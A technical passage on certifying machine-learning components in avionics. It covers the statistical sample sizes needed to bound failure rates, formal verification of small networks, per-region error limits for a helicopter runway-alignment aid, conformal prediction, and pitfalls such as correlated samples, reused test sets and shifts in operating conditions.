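| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 921,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 92 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 9.2 billion |

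For limits of 10⁻³ and below, each tenfold reduction in the limit requires ten times as much data. The calculation is already exact, so no other formula can lower this requirement. Relaxing the confidence level to 95% reduces the amount of data needed by a factor of only about three.

The low limits matter because the safety objectives require rates that low. Suppose each flight hour contains one approach, and each approach is an independent trial that may contain a dangerous run of wrong arrows. A fleet of 100 helicopters, each flying 500 hours a year, would have to fly for about 18 years without such a run to show that they occur less than once in 100,000 hours. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 184,000 years.

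A network is likely to pass this test only if its true failure rate is far below the limit of 10⁻⁵. At half the limit, it would have only a 1% chance of getting through 921,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1/87 of the limit. The developer can allow one failure in the test, but then needs about 28% more trials.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered avoiding the problem by combining several versions of a program, each with a failure rate high enough to measure, and multiplying the rates. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently. To confirm that they almost never fail together, engineers would have to observe joint failures,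 which takes as long as testing the combined system directly. The same objection applies to an ensemble of networks. A test can show that two networks both exceed τ on fewer than one input in a thousand, but not that they do so on fewer than one in a billion.

Pai's emergency braking system is near the limit of what testing can demonstrate. At his δ of 0.001, a developer could show that it meets the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign by testing it on 34,536 independent encounters with no missed sign. That is only 31% more than the 26,393 samples he calculates for the miss rate per image. But a system is likely to pass this test only if its miss rate is well below the objective.

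### Proving the limit without sampling

A mathematical proof that covers every possible input needs neither samples nor a confidence level. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents such an approach from Collins Aerospace, a US avionics manufacturer. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, the method samples or generates new data and splits the region into smaller ones, using rules that keep the amount of new data low.

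The proofs come from abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a network estimates the fuel in a tank from a few sensor readings, and engineers know from the tank's shape that the true amount in one region is between 400 and 410 kg. The solver calculates that the network's output over the whole region lies between 396 and 413 kg. The error can then be at most 14 kg, the distance from 396 to 410. If τ is 20 kg, the region is safe. If τ is 10 kg, the result is inconclusive, because the true amount may never be 410 kg at the point where the network returns 396, and the solver's range may be wider than the real one. Splitting the region narrows both ranges, which is often enough to get a conclusive result.

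If the proof succeeds in every region, it guarantees that p is exactly zero for that threshold, which no statistical test can do. The guarantee holds however often each input occurs in operation, so a change of heliport or season doesn't affect it as long as the inputs stay within the proven limits.

However, Clavière restricts the method to networks that approximate a function over a bounded, well-defined input space with few dimensions. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), an earlier paper that Clavière co-wrote, also divided the starting conditions into boxes, but to check whether a network could steer one aircraft clear of another rather than to check the size of an error. Even with both aircraft's speeds fixed, this took 198,764 boxes. Computers can check the boxes in parallel, which makes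 a number like this manageable.

The alignment network has 600 input numbers. Halving the range of each would create 2⁶⁰⁰ regions, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Many of these regions are physically impossible, since a helicopter cannot jump between samples, and a more compact description of the flight path might need far fewer numbers. Even then, there would be a more basic obstacle, because the method compares the network with a single true value for each input, and the alignment network's inputs don't determine one because they leave out the wind.

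Small networks that replace a calculation engineers already understand are better candidates. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), also from Collins Aerospace, describes them as having a few sensor inputs, each a single number with a known minimum and maximum, which excludes images. Engineers can often implement such functions without machine learning, and the network only saves memory or computing time. Cofer thinks these networks could eventually support functions up to assurance level A, which EASA's current guidance rules out. He thinks complex networks cannot yet meet the objectives.

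Formal tools are also useful when the proof fails. Cofer reports that he and two colleagues used a verification program called Marabou to examine a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The program confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. It also found a case, which a random test could easily have missed, in which the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

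For some small networks, a developer can avoid the difficult proofs by rounding the inputs. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* does this for ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks trained on a large lookup table. An extra layer rounds every input to a point on a fixed grid, so the network can receive only finitely many inputs, and a program tries them all. Solvers that analyse a network's internal calculations can be slow and vulnerable to rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and this method avoids both problems. The network loses some accuracy between grid points, but the loss is acceptable according to the paper, based on simulations.

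Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that proofs will go much further. Existing tools can handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of changing inputs. Even much faster solvers would not remove their other objection, that failures of learned models are so easy to find that a perfect model for a real-world task probably doesn't exist. If a network exceeds τ on some inputs, no one can prove that it never does. They therefore favour statistical guarantees.

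Proof and testing can be combined, however. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) uses proofs about whole regions of the input space to derive tighter statistical bounds than individual samples would give. In a simple version of this idea, a solver proves that the error stays below τ in regions that contain 90% of operational inputs, so any exceedances must come from the other 10%. If 917 independent samples from that part contain none, the rate there is at most 1% with 99.99% confidence, and p is at most 0.1%. Testing alone would need 9,206 samples without an exceedance to establish the same bound with the same confidence. But the 90% is an estimate of how often inputs fall in the proven regions during operation, so the result again depends on knowing the conditions of use.

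## Error rates for parts of the domain and for single inputs

The bounds on p limit an average over the whole operational design domain (ODD), and that average can be low even if the network nearly always fails in one region. Dalla Corte therefore adds a local limit on the exceedance rate (ExR) in individual parts of the ODD, which he calls bins.

### A bin that the global rate hides

The example with 7,284 validation samples comes from his explanation of this limit. Its six bins have assumed rather than measured error rates.

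| Bin | Light and visibility | Samples | Share of all samples | ExR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Day, over 5 km | 3,333 | 45.8% | 0.3% |
| B2 | Night, over 5 km | 2,500 | 34.3% | 0.8% |
| B3 | Dusk, 1–5 km | 1,000 | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| B4 | Night, 1–5 km | 200 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| B5 | Dusk, under 1 km | 155 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| B6 | Night, under 1 km | 96 | 1.3% | 4.8% |

Suppose the network failed on all 96 samples in B6 and did no worse elsewhere. The total would rise from 58 exceedances to about 150, and the overall rate from 0.80% to 2.06%. If these were test results, the rate would still be under the 2.39% ceiling that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a major failure, even though every crew landing at night in visibility under 1 km would get misleading guidance.

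A more precise global bound makes this worse because it allows more errors. The exact binomial rule permits 296 exceedances in 7,284 samples, so the network could fail on all 200 samples in B4 and still pass.

### The local limits

Dalla Corte's local limits on ExR are 15% for a minor failure, 7.5% for a major one, 4.5% for a hazardous one and 1.5% for a catastrophic one. Each is one and a half times the global percentage before slack. He expects a network to do worse in rare conditions, such as strong gusts, because the training data contain few examples of them. The local limit allows some decline in performance but still caps the error rate. He justifies the higher percentages on the grounds that an aircraft spends little time in such conditions.

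Short exposure is a reasonable argument about the fleet average, since B6 would contribute only 0.1 percentage points to the global rate if its error rate were 7.5%. But exposure doesn't explain the factor of one and a half, which is the same for a bin with 1% of the inputs as for one with 20%. Exposure also differs between operators. A helicopter ambulance crew that often flies at night may meet the conditions of B6 every week, so an error rate of 7.5% would affect them more than it affects the fleet on average.

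### Defining and freezing the bins

The developer has to define the bins before selecting a model, preferably from explicit parameters of the ODD. For the runway alignment aid, the bins could be ranges of ground speed, distance or height. If explicit parameters aren't enough, Dalla Corte allows criteria such as the time of day, visibility or the brightness of an image.

The developer then trains the candidate networks and calculates ExR for each bin on the validation set. The developer can repeat these calculations as often as necessary during development. After choosing a network, the developer must freeze and document the division into bins before checking the local limit on the test set.

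Freezing the bins prevents the developer from redrawing them to hide a failure. Suppose the test shows 10 exceedances among 96 samples in B6 and 3 among 155 in B5. B6's rate is 10.4%, which fails the 7.5% limit. If the developer could merge the two bins into "dusk or night, under 1 km", the combined rate would be 13 in 251, or 5.2%, which would meet the limit and hide the failure in B6.

Dalla Corte's procedure partly allows this, since it lets the developer combine bins after seeing the validation results. The test remains statistically valid because nobody has looked at the test data yet. But a developer who knows from validation that B6 is weak can merge it with a stronger neighbour. An authority could discourage this by asking for the validation rates before and after each merger.

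If a critical bin fails, the developer must either exclude its conditions from the ODD or return to development and add further constraints. Excluding B6 would give up little in this example, since it contains only 1.3% of the samples, but the aircraft would have to recognise the excluded conditions in flight. A clock and a position are enough to establish that it is night, but the system also needs a reliable measurement of visibility that doesn't depend on the network whose errors are the problem.

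### Which bins are critical

Dalla Corte applies the local limit only to critical bins and offers two rules for finding them. The developer must choose the rule in advance.

The percentile rule treats a bin as critical if its ExR is at or above the 80th percentile of the bins, which selects B5 and B6. The coverage rule instead selects bins with less than 5% coverage. If coverage means the share of samples, these are B4, B5 and B6.

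The percentile rule is relative, so some bins are critical even in an excellent network, and bad bins in a poor network can go unclassified as critical. Suppose six of ten bins have an ExR of 1% and the others have 8%, 9%, 10% and 11%. Only the worst two or three are critical, depending on how the percentile is calculated, so the limit does not apply to at least one bin above 7.5%. The calculation also matters with six bins. Dalla Corte places B5 at the 80th percentile, but under another common convention the fifth of six values is at the 75th, which would leave only B6 critical.

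The coverage rule finds bins with little data, whatever their error rates, so it would miss a common condition in which the network does badly. It also depends on how finely the developer divides the ODD, since with 25 bins the average share is only 4%.

A simpler solution is to apply the local limit to all bins. The test data already contain the results for every bin, and a bin that looked harmless in validation may be weak in the test.

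Dalla Corte also suggests adapting PAGER, a method that Thiagarajan and colleagues published in 2024. It sorts samples into four levels of expected risk, using the model's uncertainty and how well each sample fits the training data. A bin might be acceptable if most of its samples are outside the highest level. This could help to find weak regions, but the criterion is weak because a bin with 40% of its samples in the highest level would pass.

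### A limit without slack

The global limit is 5% − ε, where ε is the statistical slack, but the local limit is 7.5% with no slack subtracted. Dalla Corte leaves out the slack because the local limit is meant to spot weak areas, not to guarantee the network's overall behaviour. He also worries that a small slack would require more samples in the rare bins, so that the data set would no longer represent operation.

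Spotting weak areas is a more modest aim than proving that none exist, but 96 samples are few even for that. A limit of 7.5% permits at most 7 exceedances in B6. The table shows how often the bin would pass at different true error rates if the samples are independent.

| True failure probability in the bin | Chance of passing with 96 samples |
|---|---|
| 5% | 89% |
| 7.5% | 57% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 15% | 2% |

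The test reliably detects a bin with twice the permitted error rate. It misses a bin with a 10% error rate about a quarter of the time, and rejects an acceptable bin with a 5% rate about one time in nine. The test is useful for exploring a network during development. But the local limit also determines whether the network may operate in the conditions a bin covers, and for that decision a missed failure matters as much as it does under the global limit.

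With B6's 96 samples and a significance level δ of 0.0001, Hoeffding's two-sided formula gives a slack of 22.7 percentage points, three times the 7.5% limit. The exact binomial method gives a tighter bound, but still not one that shows B6 meets the limit. The 4.8% in B6 corresponds most closely to 5 exceedances in 96 samples, for which the upper bound on the true rate is about 10.6% at 95% confidence. At 99.99% confidence, demonstrating the limit would take at least 119 samples even with no exceedances, so B6 could not pass with 96.

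A bin with a true rate of 4.8% needs about 2,100 independent samples to have a 90% chance of passing at that confidence level. If the developer collected them by enlarging the whole test set in the same proportions, the set would grow from 7,284 to about 159,000 samples. An increase this large makes it tempting to leave out the slack, and makes it important whether the samples are representative.

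### Oversampling and weighting

A developer can collect extra samples only where they are scarce and correct for this afterwards. The global failure probability is the average of the probabilities in the bins, weighted by how often each bin occurs in operation:

p = Σ wⱼ · pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the failure probability in bin j and wⱼ is the bin's share of operational inputs. To estimate p, the developer replaces each pⱼ with the measured ExR of that bin. The number of test samples in a bin affects how precisely the developer can estimate pⱼ, but it does not change the weight wⱼ.

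Suppose the developer increases B6 from 96 to 2,100 samples, its ExR remains 4.8%, and the other bins stay the same. Night flights in poor visibility now make up 23% of the data, so the plain exceedance rate over all 9,288 samples rises from 0.80% to about 1.66% and no longer reflects the rate in operation. With the original weights, B6 counts for 1.3% and the global rate is again 0.80%.

The statistical guarantee also survives the correction. A more general form of Hoeffding's inequality covers independent results that have different probabilities and weights:

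ε = √( (ln(2/δ) / 2) · Σ wⱼ² / nⱼ )

Here nⱼ is the number of test samples in bin j. If every bin has its operational share of the samples, the sum equals 1/n and the formula reduces to the usual one. With the enlarged B6, the slack falls from 2.61 to 2.59 percentage points, so the extra samples do not weaken the global bound.

Taking samples away from the common bins would increase the slack. If the developer kept the total at 7,284 but gave each of the six bins 1,214 samples, the slack would rise to 3.76 points, because B1, which has the largest influence on p, would have about a third of its former samples.

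Dalla Corte's worry about representativeness therefore applies to a plain average but not to a weighted one, provided the developer knows the weights and the added samples represent their own bin. Knowing the weights requires data on how often each condition occurs in operation. Two thousand images from one foggy night at one heliport would provide little information about other foggy nights.

If an operator flies more at night than the developer assumed, separate results for each bin also allow the developer to change the weights and recalculate the global rate without repeating the test. This requires that the rates within the bins stay the same.

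### Testing many bins

When a developer tests many bins, each test has its own chance of giving a misleading result. Whether this requires a correction depends on what happens to the bins that fail.

Suppose the authority accepts the network only if every bin passes its test at significance level δ. A network with one bad bin is then accepted with probability at most δ, because that bin has to pass by chance. If there are several bad bins, they all have to pass by chance, which is no more likely. The developer therefore doesn't need to correct for the number of bins.

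If the developer may drop the bins that fail and keep the rest, however, as Dalla Corte's rule permits, each bad bin is a separate opportunity for error. With 100 bins just over the limit and a δ of 0.05, about five would pass by chance and remain in the ODD. The developer again corrects for this with the union bound, dividing δ by the number of bins K and testing each bin at the level δ/K. The probability that any bad bin passes is then at most K · δ/K = δ, even if the results in different bins are related.

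The correction requires few extra samples per bin. The table gives the smallest number of samples per bin that can demonstrate a 7.5% limit, assuming no exceedances and a total δ of 0.0001 across all bins.

| Number of bins | Samples needed in each bin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 119 |
| 6 | 142 |
| 100 | 178 |
| 1,024 | 208 |

With the correction, the upper bounds for all the bins hold simultaneously with 99.99% confidence. A developer can therefore drop two bins and combine the bounds for the other four into a bound for the smaller ODD without a new test. Retraining the network requires a new test, with fresh data if the old results guided the retraining.

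Many small bins also create false alarms. If a network has a true error rate of 5% in each of 20 bins, every bin is within the 7.5% limit. But with 96 samples per bin and a test that makes no allowance for chance, there is a 90% probability that the measured error rate exceeds the limit in at least one bin.

The number of samples needed per bin grows slowly, but the number of bins can grow very quickly. Splitting the range of each of ten parameters in half gives 1,024 bins, which need at least 213,000 samples in total. Further division soon leaves most bins empty, long before a bin is small enough to describe a single landing.

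### The error probability of a single input

Ideally, pilots would know how likely the guidance they see is to be wrong. For a fixed network that locates a runway in an image, this probability is either 0 or 1, and nobody can tell which without the true position. The probability that a forecast is wrong can lie between 0 and 1, because later gusts can change the outcome, but the developer can't measure it by repeating the same input, which will hardly ever recur.

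A figure such as 1.4% therefore describes a group of inputs. For an image taken at dusk in 4 km visibility, Dalla Corte's table supports at least three error rates: 0.80% for all samples, 1.6% for all dusk samples and 1.4% for dusk samples with 1–5 km visibility. Each rate is correct for its group, and the image belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem.

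The narrowest group seems the most relevant, but it also has the fewest samples. Several theorems show that, without further assumptions, no useful statistical method can avoid this trade-off and give a reliable error rate for each input separately.

### Why no method can guarantee every input

The theorem closest to the case of exceedance rates is in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020). It applies to outcomes that are either 1 or 0, such as "exceedance" or "no exceedance". A method takes test data and a new input, and returns an interval for the probability of a 1 at that input. The interval must contain the true probability with a stated confidence, whatever the distribution of the data. This is called a distribution-free guarantee, and Hoeffding's inequality gives one for the global p.

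Suppose network A has a 5% chance of an exceedance on every input, while network B always has an exceedance on 5% of inputs and never on the rest, with the bad inputs scattered without any pattern. If no input occurs twice, both networks produce exceedances on a random 5% of test inputs, so no method can tell them apart from the test data. Yet the probability of an exceedance on a new input is always 5% for A, and either 0% or 100% for B.

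An interval that is valid for both has to be wide. Suppose it may miss the true probability on at most 1% of inputs. For network B, it has to contain 100% on most of the bad inputs. The method can't identify those inputs, so it has to include 100% at least four times out of five, for good and bad inputs alike. Barber derives the exact minimum. If the true probability is t everywhere and the interval may be wrong with a smaller probability α, its average length is at least:

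1 − α / (2t)

With t = 5% and α = 1%, this is 90 percentage points. With α = 0.0001, the value that Dalla Corte uses for δ, it is 99.9 points. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger test doesn't help. Barber requires the guarantee to hold only on average over new inputs, not for each one. Even then, the intervals can be short only if nearly every input is almost certain to fail or almost certain not to, and the method can learn which inputs are which.

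Earlier theorems concern prediction ranges, such as "the helicopter will be within 200 metres of this point", which state where the true value probably lies. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that a range becomes infinitely wide if it must contain the true value with, say, 95% probability at every input and for every distribution. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a version of the same result.

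Test data can't rule out a small region where behaviour is very different. A combination of speed, height and heading that occurs once in a million inputs would be absent from 99% of test sets with 7,284 samples. In that region, the true position might be 5 or 50 kilometres from the forecast. Since any input could lie in such a region, a method that promises 95% coverage even there has to allow for any distance at every input.

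Inputs that recur exactly are an exception. If one input makes up 1% of operation, the developer can collect many results for it and ignore all others, as Vovk notes. Results for similar inputs can also help if the developer assumes that the error probability changes gradually. For example, if it changes gradually with visibility, results at 900 metres are informative about 950 metres. But the guarantee then depends on that assumption, and a network's error probability can change abruptly. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control*, a paper from 2025, still describes the impossibility results as fundamental limits, and surveys methods whose guarantees fall between average and pointwise.

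Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, tried a compromise. They gave up on single inputs and asked for coverage in every group that makes up at least a share s of all inputs. There is a simple way to get this, which is to make the overall error rate so low that no such group can have a high one. For error rates the calculation is:

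highest rate in any group of share s ≤ p / s

To guarantee a limit of 7.5% in every group at least as large as B6, which contains 1.3% of inputs, p would have to be below 0.1%. Demonstrating this with 99.99% confidence takes more than 9,000 samples without an exceedance. Barber and colleagues proved that, for prediction ranges, no method can do substantially better than this crude solution.

For a fixed network, the reason is that "every group" includes the group made up of all the inputs on which the network fails, plus enough others to reach the share s. This group's error rate is exactly p/s. Nobody would choose it in advance, because defining it requires knowing the errors. Frozen bins avoid this problem by restricting the guarantee to groups that the developer names beforehand. Lei and Wasserman call such a guarantee local validity, and explain that it works because a bin with a positive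 probability supplies repeated observations.

The collection of named groups must also be simple enough, which Barber and colleagues measure by its VC dimension. If this is too high for the number of samples, the crude solution is again the best available. One natural collection consists of all balls, where a ball contains every input within some distance of a given input. For the alignment network, which takes 600 input numbers, this collection has a VC dimension of 601. For groups as small as B6, the theorem that guarantees nearly the narrowest possible ranges would then require about 12 million samples, even if an unspecified constant in it equals 1.

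### Conformal prediction for groups

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for turning a network's single answer into a range with a guaranteed coverage. In the common "split" version, the developer sets aside calibration data that played no part in training, and records the size of the network's error on each sample. For 95% coverage with n calibration samples, the margin q is the error at this position in the list, sorted from smallest to largest:

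⌈0.95 · (n + 1)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 approaches and one forecast from each, q is the 950th smallest error. If q is 180 metres, the system reports that the helicopter will be within 180 metres of the predicted point. The guarantee holds because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 950 of them it is no larger than q. This requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent samples from the same conditions are exchangeable.

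Conformal prediction finds an error margin that the network should exceed no more often than a chosen rate, whereas a developer measuring the exceedance rate (ExR) chooses the error size first and counts how often the network exceeds it. If the 95% margin is below the operational tolerance L, at most about 5% of outputs will have an error larger than L.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give too small a margin. Vovk shows that the allowance for this is the one-sided Hoeffding slack. With 999 calibration results and a δ of 0.0001, the slack is 6.8 percentage points, so the guarantee is that at most 11.8% of errors fall outside the range, instead of 5%. His more exact version uses the binomial distribution and needs at least 180 results to guarantee 5%, with the largest error as the margin. A test with no exceedances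 needs the same number, so conformal prediction doesn't avoid the need for data.

Overall coverage, like a global ExR, hides weak groups. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation*, a 2026 paper on tracking a camera worn by a person, found coverage gaps of about 30 percentage points under a standard method. Coverage on the hardest frames was only about 75%, against an overall target of 90%. Adapting the range to the difficulty of the frame raised this to about 93%.

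Vovk's group-wise version gives a guarantee for each category. The developer sorts the calibration data into categories and calculates a separate margin for each. The margin might be 90 metres by day in good visibility and 420 metres at night in poor visibility. If L is 370 metres, the system could withhold guidance in the second case. A satellite navigation receiver does something similar when its protection level exceeds the alert limit.

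For a rare bin, the margin depends on a few extreme errors. With the 96 samples in B6, the 95% margin is the 93rd smallest error, which is the fourth largest. For 99% coverage, the margin would be the 97th smallest error, but there are only 96, so it is infinite. An infinite margin shows the developer that the bin has too few samples for that coverage and needs more data.

Bins can also overlap. A landing might belong to both "night" and "wet runway", and a developer may want a guarantee for each. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) handles overlapping groups, and also groups to which a sample belongs only with some probability. Probabilistic membership could be useful for conditions that the aircraft can't observe directly. Mondrian conformal prediction is the special case in which the bins don't overlap.

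Researchers have applied conformal prediction to several aviation tasks. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses it to enlarge the box that a detector draws around a runway, so that the box contains the whole runway at a chosen level of risk. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines it with a prediction model and a classifier that compares each case with its nearest neighbours. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists it among the ways to discard outputs that are too uncertain. The example in that paper is runway detection, with an ODD defined by distance, approach angles and the aircraft's attitude. A developer could divide the range of each into bins.

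Other methods give a separate statement for each image. The network in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) learns to estimate the runway's corners and its own uncertainty. The uncertainty estimates were well calibrated on ordinary images but slightly overconfident, which is the unsafe direction, and learned estimates have no distribution-free guarantee. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) calculates a set of camera positions and orientations that must include the true one. This works for a single image because the method relies on a mathematical model of how the camera sees a known target rather than on repeated observations. The set contained the true position in all 100 simulated landing images. The results were less precise far from the runway, where different positions produce nearly identical images.

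An aerial refuelling system comes closest to a guarantee for one part of a flight. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) calibrated the position estimate only on samples within 1 metre of contact, where errors matter most. From 481 calibration samples, it derived margins of 8 to 12 centimetres in the three directions, with a target coverage of 90%. On a separate flight, 716 of 790 samples (90.6%) fell within the margins. The paper acknowledges that the samples are not exchangeable, because samples from the same run are related and the controller and flight conditions had changed. The 790 samples also come from one flight, so they are much weaker evidence than 790 separate flights would be.

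## What can invalidate the bound

Most of the bounds above require independent results, and the 790 samples from one refuelling flight are not independent. The bounds also assume that the developer fixed the network before seeing the test data, that test conditions match operation, that the "true" values are correct, and that the tested network is the one in the aircraft. The formulas still give a number when an assumption is false, so the developer has to check each assumption separately. Dalla Corte requires applicants to validate all their assumptions but says little about how.

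### Correlated samples

In Hoeffding's formula, n is the number of independent observations, but consecutive inputs to the alignment network share 59 of their 60 time steps. The network makes five forecasts a second, and a helicopter at 120 knots covers the last 10,000 metres to the runway in 162 seconds, so one approach gives about 810 forecasts. The 49,518 samples required for a slack of 1 percentage point would therefore come from only about 61 approaches.

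The safe choice is to count each approach as one observation and use its share of exceedances, as in the Bernstein example. With n = 61 and δ = 0.0001, Hoeffding's formula gives:

ε = √(9.90 / 122) = 0.285

The slack is 28.5 percentage points instead of 1, so this test could not show that any network meets a 5% limit, even with no exceedances. To bring the slack back to 1 point, the developer would need 49,518 approaches, about a year's flying for 100 helicopters making 500 approaches each. The Bernstein formula may need fewer, but below about 460 approaches its last term alone exceeds 5 points.

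The average share of exceedances per approach can also differ from the share across all forecasts when approaches differ in length. An approach at 160 knots gives about 610 forecasts instead of 810. If half the approaches are slow with an exceedance rate of 8%, and half are flown at 160 knots with none, the average share per approach is 4%, but 4.6% of all forecasts are exceedances. The developer has to state whether the limit applies per approach or per forecast.

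Treating an approach as a single observation is pessimistic if its forecasts are only weakly related. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they measure the loss of information with the design effect. Let m be the number of forecasts per approach, v the variance of a single result, and ρ the average correlation between two results from the same approach. The sum of the m results has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is:

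m · v + m(m − 1) · ρ · v = m · v · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent results it would be m · v. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and the effective sample size is the number of forecasts divided by it:

n(effective) = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The table applies this to 49,518 forecasts with 810 per approach.

| Average correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate slack |
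|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 49,518 | 1.0 points |
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 5,450 | 3.0 points |
| 0.1 | 82 | 605 | 9.0 points |
| 1 | 810 | 61 | 28.5 points |

Even a small correlation between forecasts in the same approach matters, because each forecast shares its approach with 809 others. If exceedances come in runs of 15, as in the earlier example, the average correlation is less than 0.02, but the design effect is about 15. The 49,518 forecasts then give only as much information as about 3,300 independent ones.

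The effective sample size is useful for planning a test, but it does not guarantee a bound. Its formula describes only the variance, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires independent results, and the developer has to estimate ρ from the data. The developer should therefore compute the final bound by treating each whole approach as one sample.

Correlation between forecasts in the same approach makes the exceedance rate vary more between approaches than it would if the forecasts were independent. In the earlier example of 2,000 approaches with an average exceedance rate of 1%, the variance between approaches was 0.0024. With 700 independent forecasts per approach, it would have been about 0.000014. The ratio of these variances, about 170, is the design effect, so the 1.4 million forecasts contain about as much information as 8,250 independent ones.

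Whole approaches can be related too. Ten landings on one afternoon share the same weather, and perhaps the same pilot, so the independent unit may be a day or a heliport. The test set for the Xwing runway detector had 3,488 images from nine flights. The slack at δ = 0.0001 would be 3.8 percentage points if all the images were independent, but 74 if only the nine flights were. Durand and colleagues estimated the detector's failure probability by simulation, so they didn't need a bound from these images.

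They did prevent a related problem by never putting images from one landing sequence in both the training and the test set. Suppose a developer of the alignment aid shuffled all the forecasts and set aside a tenth for testing. Nearly every test input would have a neighbour in the training set recorded 0.2 seconds earlier or later. A program that looked up the most similar stored input and returned its recorded movement would be wrong by less than 10 metres, even in a standard-rate turn. It would pass the test without having learned anything useful for a new flight. To avoid this, the developer should assign whole flights to one set or the other before creating the time windows.

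### Tests used more than once

A developer who tests 100 finished networks on the same data and keeps the best needs the union bound. For a slack of 1 point, the required sample size rises from 49,518 to 72,544. This correction works only if the developer fixed all 100 networks before seeing any test results.

Retraining after a failed test breaks that condition. Suppose a network fails with 2,476 exceedances in 49,518 samples, or 5%, and the developer adds those 2,476 inputs to the training data. The retrained network may memorise them, which would bring the measured rate on the old test set close to zero, but it could still be wrong on 5% of new inputs. Part of the old test set is now training data, so the developer needs a new one.

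Durand and colleagues try to prevent this by giving the test data to a separate certification team. Developers send the team a model and receive evaluation results. They may learn the general characteristics of the failures, but may not train on the failed examples. This is much safer than open access, although a hint such as "the failures occur with the sun in view" still reveals something about the test data. The process also repeats until performance is satisfactory, with no correction for the number of attempts.

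The necessary correction depends on what the team reveals. Suppose it reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developers stop at the first pass. The third network, for example, can then depend on the test data only through the fact that the first two failed. The developers could have written down in advance what they would submit after each failure, so ten attempts can be treated as ten networks chosen beforehand. A slack of 1 point then requires 61,031 samples, 23% more than for a single attempt.

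If the team also reports the number of exceedances, the second network can depend on that number. The union bound then has to allow for a different second network for every possible count, and two attempts need about 107,000 samples, roughly as many as two separate test sets. If developers see the failed inputs, there are so many possible next networks that the correction is useless.

Shrinking the operational design domain (ODD) after a failed test creates a similar bias. Suppose a network errs on 5% of inputs everywhere, and the developer tests 100 samples in each of 20 bins. By chance, some bins will have eight errors and others two. If the developer drops the five worst bins, the measured rate in the rest falls to about 4.1% on average, although the true rate there is still 5%. The correction for dropping bins covers this if the developer fixed the bins before testing, but a developer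 who draws a new boundary around the observed errors needs new data.

After their own test failed, Durand and colleagues suggest switching on the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. This cutoff is a boundary of this kind, and they chose it from the same simulation run that revealed the failures. At δ = 0.0001, confirming their limit of 10⁻⁴ inside the smaller domain by plain random sampling would take about 92,000 new points with no failures.

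### Conditions that differ from the test

The bound applies to p under the test conditions. Let P(x) be the frequency of input x in the test conditions, Q(x) its frequency in operation, and e(x) the probability that the network exceeds the threshold τ on that input. If e(x) stays the same, p changes by:

p(operation) − p(test) = Σ e(x) · (Q(x) − P(x))

Because e(x) lies between 0 and 1, the worst case is a network that always fails on inputs that are more common in operation than in the test, and never fails on the others. The sum is then:

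TV = Σ max(Q(x) − P(x), 0) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

p can rise by at most the total variation distance between the test conditions and the operating conditions. If operation is identical to the test except that 1% of flying takes place in conditions that never occurred in the test, the distance is 0.01. A network with p = 4% in the test could then have a rate of up to 4.96% in service. This increase of 0.96 percentage points is about as large as the slack that the developer collected 49,518 independent samples to achieve.

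A range check on the inputs would catch the new conditions only if they took some input outside its limits, so it would miss a change in the mix of inputs within those limits. In the two-heliport example, p was five times as high at the heliport with more fast approaches, but the check would have accepted every approach if all the speeds were between 120 and 160 knots.

Separate ranges also allow combinations that nobody has tested. A helicopter at 3,000 feet and 100 metres from the runway is within both Dalla Corte's height range and his distance range, but it is almost certainly not on a stable approach. The ranges can also conflict. His table allows distances up to 10,000 metres but requires the helicopter's latitude and longitude to be within 0.05° of the runway's. On a north–south approach, 0.05° is only about 5,600 metres, so the check would keep the guidance off for the first 4,400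 metres.

Dalla Corte acknowledges that such ranges depend on expert judgement and may omit parameters that matter to the network. His alternative is a distribution discriminator, a second learned model that scores each input between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the intended conditions. It could catch the odd combinations, but no check on individual inputs can detect that fast approaches have become five times as common, because each fast approach is normal on its own.

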